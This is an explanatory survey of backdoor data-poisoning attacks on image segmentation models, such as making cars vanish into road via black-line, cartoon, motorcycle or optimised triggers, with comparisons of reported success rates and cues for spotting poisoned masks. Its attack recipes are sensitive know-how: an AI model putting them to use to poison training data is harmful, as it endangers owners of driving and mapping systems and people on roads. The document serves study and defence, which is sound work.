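# Data poisoning of image segmentation models: fine-grained and texture triggers, and how to detect them

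## Segmentation models, poisoned training data and the terms needed

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or building, to every pixel of an image. It is used in automated driving, medical imaging and satellite mapping. Segmentation models learn from large collections of examples, and a person who can alter some of those examples can plant a backdoor in the model. A model with a backdoor works normally on ordinary images but mislabels chosen objects when a particular shape, object or texture appears in the image. Altering the examples to plant a backdoor is a form of data poisoning.

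### What goes in and what comes out

A segmentation model takes a colour image as input, stored as a grid with three numbers per pixel. For each pixel, the model computes a probability for every class on a fixed list and picks the most probable class. The output is a grid of the same height and width, with one class in each cell. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs, has 19 classes and images of 2048 by 1024 pixels, so the model must classify about two million pixels per photograph.

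Each training image comes with a label mask, a grid of the same size that holds the true class of every pixel, usually drawn by human annotators. During training, software compares the model's output with the mask pixel by pixel and adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to reduce the disagreement. *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations* (Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues, 2023) uses a satellite dataset whose masks are ordinary image files with a whole number between 0 and 255 in each pixel. Anyone who can write to such a file can relabel a building as lawn by changing those numbers.

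Masks are also scarcer than images. BDD100K, another driving collection, has 100,000 images, but only 10,000 of them have segmentation masks. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, give the usual reason why people train on material they did not make. Training takes many images and a lot of computing, so users get images from the internet or from companies, rent servers, or download a finished model. Bishoff and colleagues add that researchers commonly download datasets from unregulated sources, and that more and more companies both collect satellite imagery and turn it into data products. The model owner is whoever trains or uses the resulting model. The papers often call the model owner the "victim", but they also use that word for something else.

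### A car that vanishes into the road

Suppose a car's front camera photographs a road with a parked car on it and a building behind. An attacker wants the segmentation model to label the parked car as road, so that the planning software treats the spot as free asphalt. Car is the victim class, the true class of the pixels the attacker wants mislabelled, and road is the target class, which the attacker wants the model to predict instead. *RePAIR* (Brosch and Maag, 2026) and *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) use this pair in many of their experiments.

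The attacker adds a small black square, the trigger, to some of the training photographs that contain cars. In the masks of those photographs, the attacker changes the label "car" to "road" and leaves all other labels unchanged. Training then pushes the model to label cars as cars in the unaltered photographs and as road in the altered ones. Only the square reliably separates the two groups, so the easiest way to fit both is to make the label for car pixels depend on it. That learned dependence is the backdoor. Li and colleagues also used walls and grass that were already in the photographs as triggers, so a trigger need not be artificial.

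The poison rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered. Bishoff and colleagues and Brosch and Maag use 10%, and Li and colleagues use 10% or nearly 20%, depending on the attack. A tenth of the 21,776 satellite images that Bishoff and colleagues trained on is about 2,200 images, which is a lot for an outsider to slip in, though these papers tend to describe the proportion as small. However, the rate is a share of images rather than pixels, so if cars fill a twentieth of each altered photograph, a 10% poison rate changes only 0.5% of all pixel labels.

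An attack like this one is dirty-label, because the attacker changes the labels. A clean-label attack changes only the images. To make the car vanish this way, the attacker might cover the road surface in some training photographs with an unusual texture and leave the masks alone, hoping the model will later label anything with that texture as road, including a car wrapped in it. Bishoff and colleagues tested this kind of texture attack on satellite images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes clean-label poisons as ones whose labels remain plausible, which doesn't fit the texture attack well. If an area that now shows trees is still labelled "building" in the unchanged mask, a person comparing the image and mask may well find the label odd.

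### What the attacker can and cannot do

The poisoning experiments mostly share one threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do and know. The attacker can change some of the training images and, in dirty-label attacks, their masks, but cannot choose the architecture (the design of the network), alter the training procedure or modify the finished model. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows nothing about how the owner will later run the model, and Bishoff and colleagues rule out knowledge of the training settings too. Zhang and colleagues assume a somewhat stronger attacker, who knows the task and the architectures popular for it. This attacker can also collect similar images to practise the attack on a stand-in model, but still cannot interfere with the owner's training.

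When the model is in use, the attacker must also get the trigger in front of the camera. Zhang and colleagues imagine a printed sticker on the back of a parked car, so the attacker would not need access to the vehicle that carries the model.

According to Li and colleagues, the attacker wants the model to label pixels of the victim class as the target class when the trigger appears, without anyone noticing the attack. To go unnoticed, the trigger must be unobtrusive, and the model must give normal results on ordinary images and label everything else in a triggered image about as accurately as before.

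Some attackers can do more than poison training data. Abbasi and colleagues list attackers who edit a model's parameters before passing it on, and others who use hardware attacks to flip single bits in memory. An owner who downloads a finished model is exposed to anything its supplier did to it, so results from data poisoning alone probably understate that owner's risk.

### How this differs from image classification

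Image backdoors go back to BadNets, which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published in 2017 for image classification, where a model gives a whole image a single label. They stamped a visible patch on a few training images and changed their labels. Abbasi and colleagues report that the trained model then gave the attacker's label almost every time the patch was present, while its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

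An image in a classification dataset has only one label to change, and changing it misstates what the whole image shows. A segmentation attacker relabels a region, so most of a poisoned mask is still correct, as are the labels for the building, the sky and the real road in the street scene. Segmentation also has far more possible outputs. With three classes, a classifier has three possible answers for an image, while a segmentation model has 59,049 (three to the tenth power) for an image of just ten pixels. This makes it hard to use classifier defences that try every answer the attacker might want.

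### The scores, on ten pixels

A ten-pixel version of the street scene has two building pixels (B), four car pixels (C) and four road pixels (R). In this example, the poisoned model labels every pixel correctly on the untouched image, but when the black square is present, it labels three of the four car pixels as road.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
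| True class | B | B | C | C | C | C | R | R | R | R |
| Prediction, no trigger | B | B | C | C | C | C | R | R | R | R |
| Prediction, trigger present | B | B | C | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked pixels that the model assigns to the target class. For example, if an attacker tries to make the model label four car pixels as road and it labels three of them that way, the ASR is 75%.

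Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels given the right class. It is 10 out of 10 without the trigger and 7 out of 10 with it. Large classes dominate this measure, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) is meant to correct for that. Each class's score is the number of pixels in both its predicted and true regions, divided by the number in at least one of them, and mIoU is the average of these scores. With the trigger present, car scores 1/4 because one pixel out of four overlaps. Road scores 4/7 because the model predicts seven road pixels and only four are road. Building scores 1. The mean is 0.61, while a perfect prediction scores 1.

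The clean score is a model's mIoU on unaltered images, here 1. The triggered score is its mIoU on images that contain the trigger, and here the papers part ways, because there is more than one idea of what the right answer for a triggered image is. The same ten predictions give very different results:

| Comparison for the triggered image | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | A high score means that |
|---|---|---|---|
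| True classes, all pixels | 0.70 | 0.61 | the attack failed |
| The attacker's labels (car pixels count as road) | 0.90 | 0.63 | the attack worked |
| True classes, without the car pixels | 1.00 | 1.00 | the rest of the image is unharmed |

(By the attacker's labels there is no car in the image, so the one pixel still predicted as car gives that class a score of 0 and pulls the mean down.)

Zhang and colleagues, like Brosch and Maag, leave out the victim pixels, so their score on triggered images measures only the damage to other pixels. Li and colleagues do not say how they treat the victim pixels, but they seem to compare predictions with the attacker's labels. In one of their tests, a model trained without poisoned data scored 35.3% on ordinary images and 4.0% on the same kind of images with a thin black line added. The line alone could hardly have caused so large a drop, but scoring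 against the attacker's labels would explain it. Bishoff and colleagues say only that they evaluated the model on poisoned data.

Bishoff and colleagues' software settings also compute mIoU differently, pooling the pixels of all classes before dividing, whereas the usual mIoU divides for each class and then averages the results. Pooling counts every wrong pixel twice in the denominator, once for its correct class and once for its predicted class, so a pixel accuracy of p always gives an mIoU of p / (2 − p). For the ten triggered pixels, that is 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. Their unpoisoned colour-image model has a pixel accuracy of 0.865, for which the formula gives 0.762, and they report 0.761. The plain average over its five named classes would be about 0.82. The pooled mIoU therefore gives no information beyond pixel accuracy, and a rare class could fail almost completely without changing it much.

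ASR varies less, but papers still differ in what they count as attacked. Zhang and colleagues usually count every pixel of the victim class, but when the attack is aimed at one chosen car, they count only that car's pixels. For the texture attack, Bishoff and colleagues count the pixels under the inserted texture, whatever was there before. (They call building the "source" class in that attack, but it is the class the attacker wants predicted, which is called the target class here.) Abbasi and colleagues suggest counting whole images in which the misbehaviour occurs. By that measure, the example above could score 0% or 100%, depending on whether a car with a quarter of its pixels left counts as vanished.

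An ASR also needs a baseline, since a model's ordinary errors sometimes match the target class by chance. When the target was "wall", Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 14.8% on an unpoisoned model.

### Three meanings of "fine-grained"

Li and colleagues coined the term "fine-grained attack" to distinguish their method from a direct copy of BadNets, in which every poisoned image gets the same complete mask, taken from an unrelated road scene. In their method, the new mask depends on the old one, because the attacker relabels only the pixels of chosen classes and the rest keep their true labels. The definition is loose enough to include one of their two test cases, which relabels every pixel as wall.

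Bishoff and colleagues adopted the phrase for two attacks on satellite images that relabel foliage as building. The trigger is a black line in one attack and a black square of 50 by 50 pixels in the other. They use the phrase mainly to distinguish these attacks from their texture attack.

Zhang and colleagues use "fine-grained" in another sense. Their fine-grained attacks either affect single objects, so that only the car with the sticker vanishes, or work only under a set condition, for example when the car with the sticker is also red. They use "coarse-grained" for attacks that relabel all cars as road, which Li and colleagues would call fine-grained.

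From here on, "fine-grained attack" means adding a trigger to an image and relabeling only the pixels of the victim class, as Li and colleagues and Bishoff and colleagues use the term. An instance-level attack targets a single object, and a conditional attack requires a further condition.

### What the owner can examine

The clean score is the only score above that the owner can readily compute. The triggered score and the ASR require images that contain the trigger, and the owner does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one. Researchers can report an ASR because they planted the backdoor themselves.

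That leaves the owner four things to examine: accuracy scores on ordinary images, the training images with their masks, the images the model receives in use, and the model itself, including its parameters and internal activity. How many of these the owner can examine depends on how they got the model. Abbasi and colleagues distinguish defenders who hold the training data from those who hold only the model, and defenders who can look inside the model from those who can only send it images and read the output. An owner who trained a model on a downloaded dataset can examine all four. Someone who downloaded a finished model usually has no training data to inspect, and a customer of an online service has little beyond the outputs for their own images. Many of the checks also require a set of images that the owner knows to be clean, which an owner whose data all came from one doubtful source may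 not have.

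## Attacks that add a small shape and change the labels

Li and colleagues published the first backdoor attack on segmentation models in 2021. Three later teams reimplemented it on other images, with attack success rates from 18% to 96%. Most of that variation is still unexplained.

### A black line and a rule for the labels

Li and colleagues poison an image by drawing a black line eight pixels wide across it. They write the altered image as (1 − λ)·x + λ·t, where x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and λ sets how strongly the trigger shows at each pixel. In their tests λ is always 0 or 1, so a pixel either keeps its colour or turns black. Values in between would make the line partly transparent.

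They then rewrite the mask with a table they call the attack matrix. It has a row for each true class, a column for each new label and a single 1 in every row. For the street scene with the vanishing car, the matrix looks like this:

| True class | New label: building | New label: car | New label: road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A matrix with all its 1s on the diagonal leaves the mask unchanged. Li and colleagues tested two other matrices. One moves a single 1, so that every person is labeled as a palm tree. The other puts all the 1s in the same column, so that everything is labeled as wall.

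The image-level variant copies BadNets directly and gives every poisoned image the same road-scene mask. It does not fit into such a matrix because the new mask does not depend on the original one.

### Why the model comes to depend on the line

Training favours a model that uses the line, because the line lets it reach a much lower loss. A common training loss for a pixel is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Suppose that the attack relabels 20% of the car pixels in the training masks as "road". A model that ignores the line does best by giving every car pixel an 80% probability of car and a 20% probability of road, which leaves an average loss of 0.50 per car pixel. A model that uses the line can bring the loss close to zero.

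A model that ignores the line would still predict "car" everywhere, because "car" labels outnumber the wrong ones 80% to 20%, and its attack success rate (ASR) would be zero. So a few wrong labels are not enough unless the model learns to link them to the trigger.

The poison rate can be much lower than the share of victim pixels that are relabeled, which is what matters here. In the person-to-palm attack, drawing a line on an image with no people in it changes no labels, so the poisoned images presumably all contained people. If people appear in 40% of a dataset's images, a poison rate of 20% alters half of the images that show them.

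The line may also lie far from the person whose label it changes. Segmentation networks can respond to a distant line because they use a wide area around each pixel to label it. A nearby road, for example, is good evidence for a car. *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepLab networks cover this wide area. Their filters leave gaps between the points they read, and filters with different gap sizes run in parallel. A three-by-three filter spans three cells of the network's internal grid without gaps, and seven cells with gaps of two. Abbasi and colleagues think that context also hinders the 2021 attack, because a car-shaped patch of "road" contradicts what the model has learned about where roads occur.

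### What Li and colleagues measured

They trained three networks (DeepLabv3, DenseASPP and DANet) on ADE20K, a collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. The poison rate was 10% for the everything-to-wall attack and nearly 20% for the person-to-palm attack. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| New labels | Trigger | DeepLabv3 | DenseASPP | DANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person becomes palm | black line | 77.9 | 83.2 | 81.9 |
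| Person becomes palm | a wall in the scene | 71.9 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Everything becomes wall | black line | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Everything becomes wall | a wall in the scene | 62.9 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| Mask of one road scene | black line | 96.9 | 98.8 | 97.3 |
| Mask of one road scene | grass in the scene | 63.3 | 69.5 | 70.2 |

The attacks that scored near 100% would be the least useful to an attacker. They produce the same output for every triggered image, so the model only has to detect the line, and anyone who looks at the result will see that something is wrong. Only the person-to-palm attack resembles making a car vanish. The model must find the people before it can relabel them, and these networks were not very good at finding objects (their clean scores without poisoning were 35% to 38%). This probably explains some of the person pixels that did not turn into palm. The unpoisoned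 models had an ASR of zero on this test, so the 78% to 83% is entirely due to the backdoor.

### When the trigger is already in the scene

When the trigger is a wall or grass, the attacker edits only the masks and leaves the images unchanged. For the person-to-palm attack, Li and colleagues relabelled the people in every image that also contained a wall. Once the model is in use, the attacker doesn't have to place anything in front of the camera.

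This lowered ASR by six or seven points in the person-to-palm attack and by between 27 and 49 points in the other two. Li and colleagues say that such triggers are harder for networks to memorise, which sounds right because walls vary, unlike the black line.

For the everything-to-wall attack there may be a simpler reason. Images with both a wall and a person made up nearly 20% of the data, yet the stated poison rate for this attack was only 10%. If both figures hold, at least about half of the images with walls kept their true masks, and a wall was an unreliable sign of a poisoned image. (The paper also says that all images with a wall and a person were poisoned in its fine-grained attacks, which doesn't square with the 10%. But then the images with walls and no people kept their true masks, and the problem is the same.)

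An attacker also has less control over an object trigger, because the backdoor activates whenever the object appears, including in the owner's test images. In the everything-to-wall attack, the wall trigger cut pixel accuracy on ordinary images by six to seven points and the clean score by about three. The black line changed the clean score by less than one point in every test. Combining a wall trigger with the person-to-palm rule caused a drop of at most 0.6 points, perhaps because it damages only one class out of many.

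### The same attack on satellite images

Bishoff and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory repeated the black-line attack on satellite images. Their dataset, Urban Semantic 3D (US3D), covers Atlanta, Jacksonville and Omaha, and they cut the images into tiles of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The masks have seven classes: ground, foliage, building, water, elevated roadway and two for pixels that are hard to classify. They kept all tiles from each satellite image in the same split, so the 3,142 test tiles come from images that the model did not see in training.

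They tested whether near-infrared light, which satellites record alongside the visible colours, makes a model harder to poison. Foliage is very bright in near-infrared, so a model that receives this band has extra evidence for identifying trees. All their models were versions of DeepLabv3, with four input designs. One received only near-infrared and one only the three colour channels (RGB). The early-fusion model received all four channels stacked into one image. The late-fusion model ran colour and near-infrared through separate networks and joined the results before the final classification.

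They poisoned 10% of the training images with the line or the square, so that foliage would be read as building. The ASR in per cent was:

| Input design | Black line | Black square |
|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| RGB only | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Early fusion | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| Late fusion | 93.7 | 92.8 |

Bishoff and colleagues give no ASR for an unpoisoned model, but their other results imply that ordinary mistakes could produce an ASR of 25% at most. The unpoisoned models scored at least 0.75 for foliage on overlap between predicted and true regions, and that score can never exceed the share of foliage pixels that the model labels correctly. They define ASR as the accuracy of the target class when the trigger is present, so if genuine building pixels count towards it, the true ASR for foliage could be somewhat lower.

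The four designs differed by at most 1.6 points for the line and 0.4 for the square, so none offered real protection. With a black shape in the image, even models that received the band in which foliage stands out best labeled most of the foliage as buildings.

It doesn't support a ranking of the designs, though Bishoff and colleagues draw one. They conclude that combining colour and near-infrared improves accuracy at the expense of robustness, and that the near-infrared model is the most robust by an "extremely small advantage". But late fusion has the highest ASR for the line and shares the lowest for the square. They did train five RGB models from different random starting points to see how much results vary by chance, but those models were unpoisoned, so the exercise says nothing about how much the ASR varies. (The poisoned models also scored higher on clean images than the unpoisoned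 ones, which is odd in itself.)

The results also don't cover a trigger that shows up in only some of the bands. The near-infrared model reacted to both shapes, so both must have been visible in near-infrared, but an object that looks black to the eye might not be visible in that band.

### Why one test found only 18%

Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the 2021 attack as a baseline for their own attacks, which use optimised triggers. It reached an ASR of 18% on the street photographs of BDD100K, about 60 points below the 78% to 83% of the person-to-palm attack. The person-to-palm attack is the right comparison because the results near 99% come from attacks that give every triggered image the same output.

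The *ConSeg* tests make this stranger. Abbasi and colleagues also rebuilt the 2021 attack and got 72% to 87% on BDD100K, depending on the network, and 74% to 96% on Cityscapes. The two papers share an author, Leo Zhang of Griffith University.

| | Li and colleagues | Bishoff and colleagues | Abbasi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | black line, 8 pixels wide | black line or square | a building | black line, probably much thicker |
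| Dataset | ADE20K | US3D | BDD100K | BDD100K |
| Relabelling | person to palm | foliage to building | person to sidewalk | object to background, probably car to road |
| Poison rate | nearly 20% | 10% | 10% | probably 20% |
| Network | DeepLabv3, DenseASPP, DANet | DeepLabv3 | DeepLabv3+, PSPNet, CFNet | ConvNeXt-T |
| ASR | 78–83% | 92–94% | 72–87% | 18% |

The metric can't be the reason, since both teams count all pixels of the victim class in attacks of this kind.

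The poison rate is an unlikely cause too. Zhang and colleagues say they used consistent settings for all the rebuilt attacks, and the main results for their own attacks match those they list for a rate of 20%, so the 2021 attack probably had 20% as well. That is as much as Li and colleagues used and twice what the other two teams used. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Semantic Segmentation Models*, Chobola, Usynin and Kaissis (2022) criticized earlier work for not testing how success depends on the poison rate. Zhang and colleagues have since tested this for their own triggers. Their car-to-road attack reached 88% at a rate of 5% and 94% at 50%, a difference much too small to explain a result of 18%.

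The paper's own figures suggest that the line changed the images a lot, so it was probably not too faint or too thin. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each trigger alters an image by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the change grows. For the 2021 attack it was 10.74 decibels, or an average squared change of about 5,500 per colour value on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Turning a pure white pixel black changes each value by 255, or 65,025 when squared. To reach that average, black would have to cover more than 8% of an all-white image, and a larger share of any real photograph. A line eight pixels high across an image 512 pixels high covers 1.6%. Either Zhang and colleagues used a far bigger trigger than the original, in which case they were not testing quite the same attack, or they calculated the ratio in some unusual way.

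The dataset alone doesn't explain it either, given the *ConSeg* results on BDD100K. For those experiments, Abbasi and colleagues also shrank the images to 256 by 256 pixels and used a building as the trigger. Most street photographs contain buildings, so they probably pasted in one particular building. Even so, object triggers did worse than the black line in the original experiments, so one would expect the building trigger to be weaker.

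The network is perhaps the best remaining explanation. Brosch and Maag did not test the 2021 attack, but they found that a later one, which uses a sticker-like patch as its trigger, had an ASR of 89% to 97% on DeepLabV3+ and only 26% to 29% on SegFormer, with the same dataset and poison rate. ConvNeXt-T can be backdoored, since Zhang and colleagues got an ASR of 83% on it with the same kind of patch. If the network is the cause, it must therefore be something about how ConvNeXt-T handles a line.

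The distance between trigger and victim may contribute. When Zhang and colleagues moved their own trigger from the centre of the car to a random place outside it, the ASR fell from 94% to 70%. A line at the edge of the picture is usually some distance from the car, but so it was from the people in ADE20K and the trees in US3D.

The choice of victim class greatly affects the results in their experiments. With road as the target, their own attack succeeded on 94% of car pixels, 75% of person pixels and 1% of train pixels, and they attribute the last figure to how rarely trains appear in the data. If they tested the 2021 attack on cars, the default for their own attack, they used the easiest of the victim classes. A rarer class could explain the 18%, but nothing in the paper suggests they used one.

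Two more guesses concern the training. Settings that suit one attack may not suit another, and researchers have little reason to tune a rival method. Random cropping, which is common in segmentation training, could also remove the line from many poisoned images but leave the false labels, weakening the link between the line and those labels.

The networks and datasets differed, and the trigger sizes probably did too, but none of these differences has been shown to cause the low result. To find the cause, someone would have to train DeepLabv3 and ConvNeXt-T on the same poisoned copy of BDD100K, with the original eight-pixel line.

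## Attacks that choose the trigger's form, place and victims

A black line seems to be a poor trigger for street scenes, even on the kind of network where it worked well with other images. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, drew the eight-pixel line along the top of 5% of the Cityscapes training photographs, relabelled the cars as road and trained DeepLabV3. The ASR was 35%, compared with 62% when they used a small cartoon picture instead of the line. This makes the 18% that Zhang and colleagues measured on BDD100K less surprising and weakens the case that Zhang and colleagues' network caused the low rate, although they probably poisoned four times the share of images.

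The later dirty-label attacks keep the false labels that Li and colleagues introduced but change where the trigger goes, what it looks like, which objects it affects, or what else in the mask is wrong.

### A patch that selects its own victim

Li and colleagues had to choose the victim class before they poisoned the data. Mao, Qian and colleagues removed that requirement in *Object-free backdoor attack and defense on semantic segmentation* (2023). As Abbasi and colleagues describe it, the attacker puts the trigger on objects of any class in the training images, and the trained model then mislabels whatever object carries the trigger. The attacker can therefore wait until the model is in use to choose whether to hide a car or a cyclist.

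The trigger is a grid-shaped, high-contrast patch on the object whose label changes. The network can probably learn the link between the patch and the new label easily, because it needs little context from distant parts of the image. However, the attacker has to get the patch onto that object.

Two rival teams rebuilt the attack. Lan and colleagues measured an ASR of 60% with DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, and Zhang and colleagues measured 79% with ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K. (Lan and colleagues give a poison rate of 10% for this comparison, but the figures they list for their own attacks are the ones they got at 5%.)

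This attack should leave an unusual pattern in the training data. An auditor who collected all the objects with the patch would find that objects from several classes had the same wrong label, which ordinary annotation mistakes are unlikely to produce.

### A picture beside the car, or false labels everywhere

The Influencer attack has the opposite restriction. The trigger may go anywhere except on the victim, since an attacker who puts up a roadside poster can't control how close the cars come. Lan and colleagues used a 55 by 55 pixel Hello Kitty picture in 1024 by 512 pixel photographs, where it covered about 0.6% of the area. In the basic version, they put the picture in a random place and relabelled all the cars as road.

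They then tried two ways to strengthen the attack. In the first, they placed the trigger picture as close as possible to a victim car in each poisoned photograph. In the second, they kept the random placement but also gave false labels to 50,000 pixels scattered over the mask, picking each label from the classes present in that image. Nothing at a scattered pixel explains its label, so the network can only reduce its error there by using the rest of the image to work out which classes are present. Lan and colleagues think this makes the network rely more on distant context, including a distant trigger.

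The table gives the ASR in per cent for DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes.

| Poison rate | Random place | Next to a car | Random place, scattered false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.7 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| 5% | 62.1 | 82.5 | 92.5 |
| 10% | 72.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| 20% | 93.0 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

An unpoisoned model scored 0.1%. Thirty altered photographs with scattered labels, 1% of the Cityscapes training set, were enough to make the model classify two thirds of the car pixels as road. An outsider could insert 30 files far more easily than a tenth of a dataset.

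These figures match the paper's results for triggers within 60 pixels of a car. Lan and colleagues also tested the trigger 120 to 150 pixels away, at a poison rate of 5%. The ASR fell from 62% to 55% for the plain attack and from 82% to 46% for the one trained with nearby triggers, but stayed at 91% with scattered labels. Combining nearby triggers with scattered labels gave 94% close up and 46% far away, perhaps because the network learns the nearby link first and learning a longer one then adds little.

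The paper has similar distance results for two more networks and for a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, but many of them don't look like separate measurements. At a poison rate of 1%, for example, the four SegFormer results for the plain attack are all 2.30 times the DeepLabV3 results, to within rounding. Several PSPNet and PASCAL VOC rows show the same pattern with other multipliers. It is safer to treat the distance effect as measured on one network and one dataset. (Even there, one table puts the distant result for scattered labels at 91% and another puts it at 84%.)

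The picture's content made little difference, and an apple and a conference logo did about as well as Hello Kitty. Size mattered much more. At a poison rate of 10%, pictures of 25 by 25 pixels or smaller had an ASR below 1%, while those of 55 by 55 pixels reached 73%.

The scattered labels are easy to spot because they cover almost a tenth of the mask at this image size and appear as coloured grain across regions that a human annotator would have filled in smoothly. The other two versions leave only the picture and the mislabelled cars as evidence of the attack.

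### A natural object and twenty stray pixels

ConSeg uses an object that belongs in the scene as its trigger, rather than a cartoon. Abbasi and colleagues cut an object such as a motorcycle out of one training image and paste it into others, together with its correct label. They then relabel the victim class as the target class. They also find the five classes that most often appear alongside the target class and give each of those labels to four random pixels inside the victim region.

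These stray labels are meant to reduce the clash of context that, in their view, limited the 2021 attack. A few pixels of sidewalk, car or terrain inside a rider-shaped patch of "road" add some of a road's usual surroundings. In their tests, the ASR hardly changed with one to three of these context classes, rose by about five points with four, and rose again with five.

That is some evidence that the extra labels help, but it doesn't show why. Abbasi and colleagues did not try stray labels from unrelated classes, which would have separated the effect of context from the effect of noise. Lan and colleagues ran a similar test with their scattered labels. Labels from the same image strengthened their attack most consistently, while a single fixed class weakened it, which fits the context explanation.

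With 10% of the training images poisoned, ConSeg's attack success rate was 94% to nearly 100% across six network designs and three datasets. Rebuilt versions of the Influencer attack had success rates of 83% to 100%, and the 2021 attack averaged almost 16 percentage points lower than ConSeg.

Abbasi and colleagues don't report how often the poisoned model labels riders as road when there is no trigger. That rate matters because almost nothing they did to the trigger lowered the ASR by much. Other motorcycles, including some from another dataset, gave 94% to 95%. So did some positions hundreds of pixels from the original one, though one of those tests had only two usable images. The ASR also stayed high for triggers of just 5 by 5 pixels, which is hardly enough to recognise a motorcycle. The backdoor may really be that flexible, or the model may mislabel many riders even without a trigger.

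A clean ASR would settle this, but the clean score can't, because riders are one of many classes and the model could fail on all of them without lowering the average much.

An auditor can look for the same cut-out object repeated across images, because every poisoned image contains it. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Cityscapes would have about 300 copies. In that dataset the object was a motorcycle, and it sat in areas that have no class, which is unusual for a motorcycle. The masks also contain isolated pixels of sidewalk or terrain inside a person-shaped region labeled "road". The motorcycle itself is labeled correctly, so checking it alone would find nothing wrong.

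### One car, two cameras

Most of the attacks so far relabel every object of the victim class in a poisoned image. In *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) relabel only the car that carries the trigger. The other cars keep their correct labels, so training links the trigger to one object rather than to the whole class.

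Jiao and colleagues used models that combine a colour image with a thermal image, in which brightness reflects heat. The trigger therefore has two parts, a coloured texture and a black-and-white checkerboard for the thermal image. They adjusted both parts until an unpoisoned model tended to read the patched car as the target class, so the ASR was 9% even without poisoning. Poisoning then strengthens this partial association.

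They compared this pair with a Hello Kitty picture in colour and greyscale. FMB and MFNet are datasets of paired street images. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent at three poison rates.

| Trigger pair | FMB, 1% | FMB, 5% | FMB, 10% | MFNet, 1% | MFNet, 5% | MFNet, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 34.1 | 65.5 | 79.2 | 31.2 | 81.4 | 88.9 |
| Optimised | 68.5 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 39.1 | 85.1 | 86.0 |
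| Optimised, mostly transparent | 24.7 | 85.1 | 87.6 | 23.4 | 81.0 | 85.8 |

Optimisation helps most when the attacker can alter only a few images. On FMB, optimising the trigger doubled the ASR when the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, or 12 image pairs. On MFNet, the cartoon trigger had a higher ASR than the optimised one by the time the poisoning rate reached 10%.

These results assume a well-informed attacker. Jiao and colleagues optimised the trigger using a clean model and all the victim objects in the training set, and they appear to have attacked the same type of network. They also skipped objects smaller than twice the trigger's area, so the ASR for small or distant cars could be lower.

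The clean score fell from 49.8% to 45.3% at a poison rate of 1% and stayed around 45% at higher rates. Jiao and colleagues call the scores stable, but the drop is larger than the other attacks usually caused. The poison probably didn't cause all of it, since 12 altered pairs out of 1,220 could hardly lower the score by 4.5 points when ten times as many lowered it no further. The clean comparison model may have been trained somewhat differently.

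In the poisoned data, one car has a wrong label while its neighbours have correct ones. The opaque trigger is visible in both images. The mostly transparent one is nearly invisible in the colour image, so a reviewer checking only colour images could miss it, though the car's label would still be wrong.

### BADSEG: four kinds of substitution

Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier work focused too narrowly on attacks that make a model label objects as background. Their framework, BADSEG, divides classes into countable objects, such as cars and people, and background, such as road and sky. The victim and target classes can each come from either group, which gives four combinations. The table gives the ASR in per cent for BDD100K with 20% of the training images poisoned.

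| Change | Class pair tested | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object to object | car to person | 93.5 | 90.9 | 93.7 |
| Object to background | car to road | 94.3 | 93.3 | 91.0 |
| Background to object | road to car | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.9 |
| Background to background | sidewalk to road | 93.2 | 93.2 | 90.5 |

All the values lie between about 0.91 and 0.98. The third row, for phantom cars, has the highest value, but unlike the others it covers only the area where the attacker wants a car to appear.

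The combinations also create different risks. A vehicle could hit a car missing from the model's output, drive onto a sidewalk labelled as road, or brake for a car that isn't there. An owner who tests only for missing objects would overlook the last two.

### One car, or only red cars

BADSEG can also target single objects. When Zhang and colleagues put the trigger on one car, the model labelled 91% of that car's pixels as road. In the version where the target class was person, it labelled 89% of them as person.

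A selective attack must also leave the other cars alone, and the triggered score offers some indirect evidence that this one does. The score is an average over 19 classes, and in these tests it appears to exclude only the targeted car. If the attack had made the other cars vanish too, the triggered score should have fallen by several points, but it was 0.642, compared with a clean score of 0.646.

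The conditional attack is meant to work only when the car with the trigger is red. With the largest share of poisoned images showing such a car, the model labeled 92% of the attacked pixels as road or 99% as person, depending on the attacker's target. When that share was only 1%, the ASR was still 90% for road and 95% for person. The paper doesn't explain what the other poisoned images contained. Zhang and colleagues also give no figure for blue or white cars with the trigger, so it isn't clear whether the model learned to respond only to red cars with the trigger or to any car with it.

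If the condition does hold, an owner who knows the exact sticker could still test it on a dozen cars and see nothing unusual because none of them was red.

### Searching for a trigger on a substitute model

Zhang and colleagues use software to choose the trigger's shape, size, place, number and opacity. Their options for attacks on objects allow 2,520 combinations, too many to train a model for each. The software searches these combinations using the attacker's own substitute model.

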